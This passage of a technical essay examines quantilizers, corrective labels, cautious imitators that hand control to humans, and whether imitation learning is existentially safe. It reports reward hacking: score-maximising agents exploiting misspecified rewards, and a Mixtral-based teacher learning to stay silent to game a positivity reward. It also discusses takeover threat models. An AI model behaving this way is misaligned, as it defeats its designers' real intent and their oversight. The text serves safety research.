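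The same gap appears if we count visits to states instead of whole trajectories. If costs arise in particular states and the quantilizer visits every state at most r times as often as people do, its expected cost is at most r times theirs. But people never or almost never visit an unreached state, so a single visit by the quantilizer makes r infinite or enormous. Labels can train a policy to act in that state, but they don't change how often people go there.

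### One answer where people would vary

A quantilizer samples from the highest-scoring fraction q of human actions, so its base distribution must reflect how much people vary. Suppose that in some state 90% of pilots would turn left and 10% would turn right, and that turning right scores better. With the true distribution and q = 0.1, the quantilizer always turns right. DAgger usually collects one label per state, and here it would probably be "left". If the learner is a classifier that outputs only its best guess, the base distribution for that state then contains only "left", and the quantilizer turns left, as a plain imitator would. Training with squared error can be worse, because the only action in the base may be an average that no pilot would choose.

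A learner can keep the spread of the labels if it outputs probabilities, trains with the logarithmic loss, and sees many labels from similar states. But the frequencies of rare actions are difficult to estimate. If 100 labels contain no example of some reckless manoeuvre, its true frequency could still be as high as 3%. Suppose pilots would try it once in 10,000 times, but the model estimates one in 100. If the manoeuvre scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it every time, whereas with the correct estimate it would choose it at most 1% of the time.

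It is unclear which spread of actions the designer wants. A good enough model of one pilot at one moment might predict the next turn almost with certainty. The variety comes from differences in pilot, mood and small circumstances, such as what someone happened to notice. To capture it, several people could label each state, or one person could label slightly altered versions of it on different days. Either way, the designer needs many labels in the states where each label already takes longest.

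### Quantilizers trained on human play

Carey's experiments are the closest thing to a test of these ideas, although they used ordinary recordings and no corrective labels. In each of three simulated tasks, the score differed from what Carey really wanted:

| Task | Human runs | What the score rewarded | What Carey wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Being far to the right | Reaching the finish quickly |
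| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,835 | Leaning forward | Staying up and moving forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points | Points without trapping the ball between two bumpers |

Programs that simply maximised the score exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball and let it bounce. The quantilizers did better on every task.

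The quantilizers were less impressive when compared with plain imitation of all the human runs. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than the imitator, but those with larger q gained little. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Of the three tasks, Taylor's guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, because the left-out part of the reward could never be positive there.

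The amount of data may be part of the reason. These quantilizers clone only the best-scoring runs, and the top 1% of each dataset is about 38 runs of Hopper, 9 of Mountain Car and 4 of Video Pinball. A policy cloned from four games will probably meet unfamiliar states sooner than one cloned from 380. If so, a smaller q raises both the cost of the learned base and the factor 1/q. This is a guess, because Carey didn't measure how often the policies left the states people had visited.

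The Hopper system also lost much of the spread. Its networks gave probabilities for moving each joint backwards, keeping it still or moving it forwards, and the robot then made the average movement.

Nobody seems to have published a quantilizer trained on DAgger's labels. A designer who has such labels can train on all of them, use them only to steer the system back to states people reach, or leave them out and have the system stop or call a human.

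### Train on all the labels

The drop from 0.11 to 0.02 in the worked example is the argument for including the labels in the base distribution. Without them the model can only extrapolate, and a pilot's advice about a nearby tree trunk is better than extrapolation in almost every way.

But a small number of labels can have a large influence. Even if labels from unreached states make up only 1% of the training data, they are all the evidence the model has about those states, so the base will include any systematic error in them.

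It is also doubtful whether anyone could collect enough of these labels. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* studies a reinforcement-learning agent that maximises reward while keeping its KL divergence from an imitator within a budget. This agent is related to the quantilizer, which meets such a budget automatically because its divergence from its base is at most log(1/q), or 2.3 for q = 0.1. The paper's theory uses an idealised imitator that considers every program that might describe the human, gives shorter programs more weight, and lowers the weight of programs that predict badly.

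Suppose that something simple happens for the first time ever, and call this event E. The paper's main theorem is that some policy then gets nearly the highest possible reward, while its KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, is at most about

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ).

Here K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, U is the measure of reward, and d is a constant for some general-purpose code. In the last term, v is the reward the policy must exceed, and ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far. The limit doesn't depend on how safe the humans were or on how long they demonstrated.

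The proof pairs any program that describes the human well with a second one that behaves identically until E happens and afterwards does whatever earns the most reward. The second program is longer by only Δ, the number of bits in the formula. Both programs fit the human data equally well, because E has never happened. So the imitator has to give the altered programs a share of at least about 2^−Δ of its belief, and a reward-seeking agent can use that share.

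A corrective label taken after E would help a good deal here, because the person does something ordinary where the altered program predicted something else, and the program loses weight. But that label only deals with one event. The paper also proves that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any unbounded computable function. There will therefore always be a fairly simple event that hasn't happened yet, and labels taken after earlier events don't rule out a program that switches at the next one.

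The theorem alone poses little threat to a quantilizer with a moderate q. If Δ were 10 bits, the altered programs would have about a thousandth of the weight, and a quantilizer with q = 0.001 might choose almost nothing but those programs. But real code for planning would presumably take hundreds of bits, so their share would be negligible at q = 0.1. Ordinary experience also suggests that people mostly carry on as usual when something simple happens for the first time, as a driver does on first seeing a purple lorry.

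The paper's experiment is more worrying, because real imitators were much easier to lead astray than that. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student, and both started from the same language model, Mixtral. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and an empty reply counted as neutral, worth 0.5 out of 1. With a budget of 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. With 10 nats, it did this only some of the time. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

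A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a quantilizer with q of about 1 in 22,000, and the paper calls it implausible that the teacher stays silent in even that small a share of real conversations. But an ordinary quantilizer, with q = 0.1, is far less selective, so the experiment doesn't show that it would fail in this way.

The agent's use of its budget looks a lot like drift. The first few empty replies used a large share. By then, hardly any human teacher would have produced such a transcript, and Mixtral continued the pattern by predicting more silence, so each further empty reply used almost none of the budget. Corrective labels could do real good at this point. If human teachers labelled such transcripts with something to say, and the model came to assign silence a probability of only 1%, each silent turn would use 4.6 nats, and a budget of 20 would allow only four. The experiment therefore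 supports adding labels in strange states that people have found, but it also illustrates the risk from states that nobody has found.

A program can also learn from human corrections without copying them. *GAINS* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method, treats human interventions as inconsistent signals. In one task, a robot pushes boxes towards goals. Early in training, this sometimes succeeds, but it often makes the human step in or sends a box out of the workspace. The program learns how widely the results of each action vary, and favours cautious actions while the results vary widely. It uses the human's interventions as warnings that an action is risky, and these can be useful even if they aren't typical human behaviour.

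### Use labels only to get back

The designer can also keep two policies. The human base distribution is trained on recordings of people doing the task, and a separate recovery policy is trained on corrective labels only to return to a state that people visit. Software that detects unfamiliar states switches between them, and the quantilizer doesn't rank or select anything while the recovery policy is running.

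This shortens the time spent in strange states. Suppose each step outside carries a 1% chance of a crash. A policy that takes 5 steps to return crashes in 4.9% of its departures, while one that takes 50 steps crashes in 39.5%, even though its individual actions are just as safe. A quick return also makes the labels easier to check, because anyone can see whether the drone got back to a clear path. The labels' lack of variety no longer matters, because nobody presents them as samples of human behaviour and one good action is enough for getting away from a tree.

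*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes a way to score actions that would suit such a policy. An action's value combines the task rewards with a safety reward for each state. After an action recovers safety, its value accumulates positive task rewards again as long as the policy stays safe. The scoring therefore favors returning to safety, even without an explicit instruction to do so.

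The recovery policy should return the system to states that people visit often. Suppose it always returns to a position that only 0.01% of human runs pass through. If 2% of the system's runs leave and come back that way, they visit that position 200 times as often as people do, and the bound on the expected loss from there rises by the same factor. Sometimes no recovery is possible, as when a bicycle has fallen over. In other cases, the safe action doesn't lead back to normal states. A car facing the wrong way on a motorway should get onto the shoulder and stop, and a model of ordinary driving doesn't cover what comes next.

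There is a deeper problem when the state includes the history, because no action can undo the past. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, the imitator bases its next action on the whole history, and the altered programs in the proof switch once E has happened at any time. The drone largely avoids this problem, because once it is back in open air and its last few commands are normal, its earlier trouble hardly affects its policy. A program that repairs software still has its 29 useless moves in the record it reads after it has found the right file. Its designers could delete those moves, but then the program would have no record of changes it had made along the way.

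### Stop or hand over

If the human data run out, the system can also stop acting on its own. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) worked out the theory of such an imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It learns while it acts, in an environment that never resets, so it can't start over after a bad mistake.

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the human and a prior weight for each. At every step it does the following:

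1. It updates the weights, using only the actions that the human chose.
2. It keeps a top set of models. A model gets in if its weight is at least α times the total weight of all the models that rank as high or higher, itself included. A small α lets in more models.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to it.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it hands over to the human, who chooses the action and takes it.

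Suppose one model in the top set predicts that a driver would brake 55% of the time and swerve 45%, and another predicts 90% and 10%. The imitator brakes with probability 0.55, swerves with probability 0.10, and asks for help with probability 0.35. It hardly ever asks in familiar states, where the models agree, but it nearly always asks in states where the human data are no guide, because the models should disagree there.

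Cohen and colleagues assume that the list contains a true model of the human, and call its prior weight w. They prove five things:

- The probability of asking falls over time. If θ is that probability at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all future steps is at most |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible actions.
- The true model stays in the top set for ever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. The remaining results are about the cases where it does.
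- The imitator's own action probabilities converge to the human's.
- The KL divergence between what happens under the imitator and what would have happened under the human grows no faster than the number of steps to the power 2/3. A task 1,000 times as long has a limit about 100 times as high, so the difference per step shrinks.
- If an event is very unlikely when the human acts throughout, it is also unlikely when the imitator does. The limit falls slowly, though. For very rare events, doubling the number of zeros after the decimal point in the human's probability divides it by roughly eight.

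The last two results address the worry about states no human would reach, because they cover which states the system ends up in as well as whether it picks the right action in a given state. An imitator like this seldom enters states that the human would avoid.

With two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the true model stays in the top set with a probability of at least 99%. But the limit on the sum of θ³ is about 5 × 10¹⁹, so the imitator could ask for help at every step for longer than any task will last. In practice it can ask far less often. Cohen and colleagues simulated an assistant at a travel agency that picks restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million possible models of the employee it imitates. Over 32,768 steps, the assistant asked for help 487 times on average, or about 4% of the times a client needed a restaurant. No client left in any of the 20 runs. However,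 learning the fixed tastes of three clients is much easier than learning to act in a forest.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* uses this imitator in place of the ordinary kind. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model in the top set, so if the true model is in that set, it never gives an action more probability than the human does. The paper proves that an agent within some KL budget of this imitator is therefore within the same budget of the human.

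The argument carries over to quantilizers. Let ν be the cautious imitator's probability for a trajectory and μ the human's. A quantilizer that draws from ν satisfies

Q(a) ≤ ν(a)/q ≤ μ(a)/q,

so for runs it completes by itself, the human cost appears in the bound instead of the learned one. In the worked example, those runs add at most 0.01 to the expected cost, the same limit as for the true human distribution. Unlike corrective labels, this method closes the gap without anyone having to trust a figure such as 0.05.

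The drawback of the cautious imitator is that it can't complete many runs by itself. Even if it asks for help at only 1% of steps, most 100-step runs will need help at some point, and someone has to be available to give it. In principle, the imitator could give zero probability to every action and only ask for help. It is also hard to build. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes it as intractable and leaves open how to approximate it. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the top set, but the paper expresses reluctance to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the same possibility.

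Two of the assumptions are doubtful when the expert is a person. The first is that the list includes a true model of the human, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many settings. The second, which they call fairness, applies to the results about events. It requires that the world and the human react the same way whether the imitator or the human took the earlier actions. People may well break this condition, since their corrections depend partly on how competent they think the machine is.

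These handovers also produce data. When a person takes over in a state no human would reach, their actions are close to placement behaviour, and the algorithm adds them to the human record without distinguishing them from the rest. A designer who wants to exclude corrective labels from the base would therefore have to decide whether to exclude takeover data too.

When no human is available, the system has to stop or fall back on something safe. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) has a rule for when to switch to a separate safety policy. The program estimates a range of possible results for the action it is considering, averages only the worst of them, and compares that average with a threshold. With ten estimates and a setting of 0.2, it would average the two worst. An action that usually works out well can still trigger the switch if its worst results are bad enough.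 The safety policy doesn't have to be human, and whether it is hardly matters for a task like stopping a drone in mid-air.

### Is a good imitator safe anyway?

None of this would be urgent if a good enough imitator of humans could be trusted in any state it reached. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues for something close to that, at least for the worst outcomes. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator will probably be a good one.

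This is convincing for an imitator that stays in the kinds of situation people get into. In a state no human has reached, there is no human behaviour to compare it with, so "a poor imitation" has to mean that it differs from what a person *would* do there. That is easy to judge for human extinction. It is harder for control, because one reason nobody has taken over the world is that nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could.

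Cohen and Hutter partly answer this in their reply to a different objection, that an imitator might take itself for the villain in a story about a superintelligence and play the part. They argue that a human author can describe a takeover in a story but can't write a plan that would work in reality, so a program that imitates the author can't either. On this view, an imitator in a strange state is still limited to roughly human abilities. Small errors also seem much more likely to make a policy behave incoherently than to give it great power. This protects against extinction but not against ordinary damage, such as a cloned drone flying into a tree.

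Cohen and Hutter also respond to the objection that an imitator might conclude that people act optimally in certain contexts, and then pursue the same goals far more ruthlessly than people do. They answer that a model which is human in most contexts and optimal in a few special ones would be curiously cumbersome. This seems at first to contradict the theorem about event E, from a paper they also co-wrote, because the altered programs in its proof are exactly of that type.

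The two positions are compatible once we consider how the system uses its imitator. Cumbersome models get little weight, so an imitator that just samples its next action will rarely follow one. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* also treats such behaviour as fairly unlikely in direct samples. The problem arises when a system searches the imitator's unlikely options for a high score. A quantilizer does search, but it can make any option at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the imitator. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore supports a quantilizer with q = 0.1 almost as well as it supports plain imitation, but gives little reassurance at q = 0.000001.

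The argument also depends on the training data coming from humans. A skilled pilot's corrective labels meet this condition, even if the pilot would never have reached the state. Labels from a stronger language model don't meet it, and in states that only that model has labeled, neither the history of what people have done nor the limits of what they can do applies to the trained policy's behavior.
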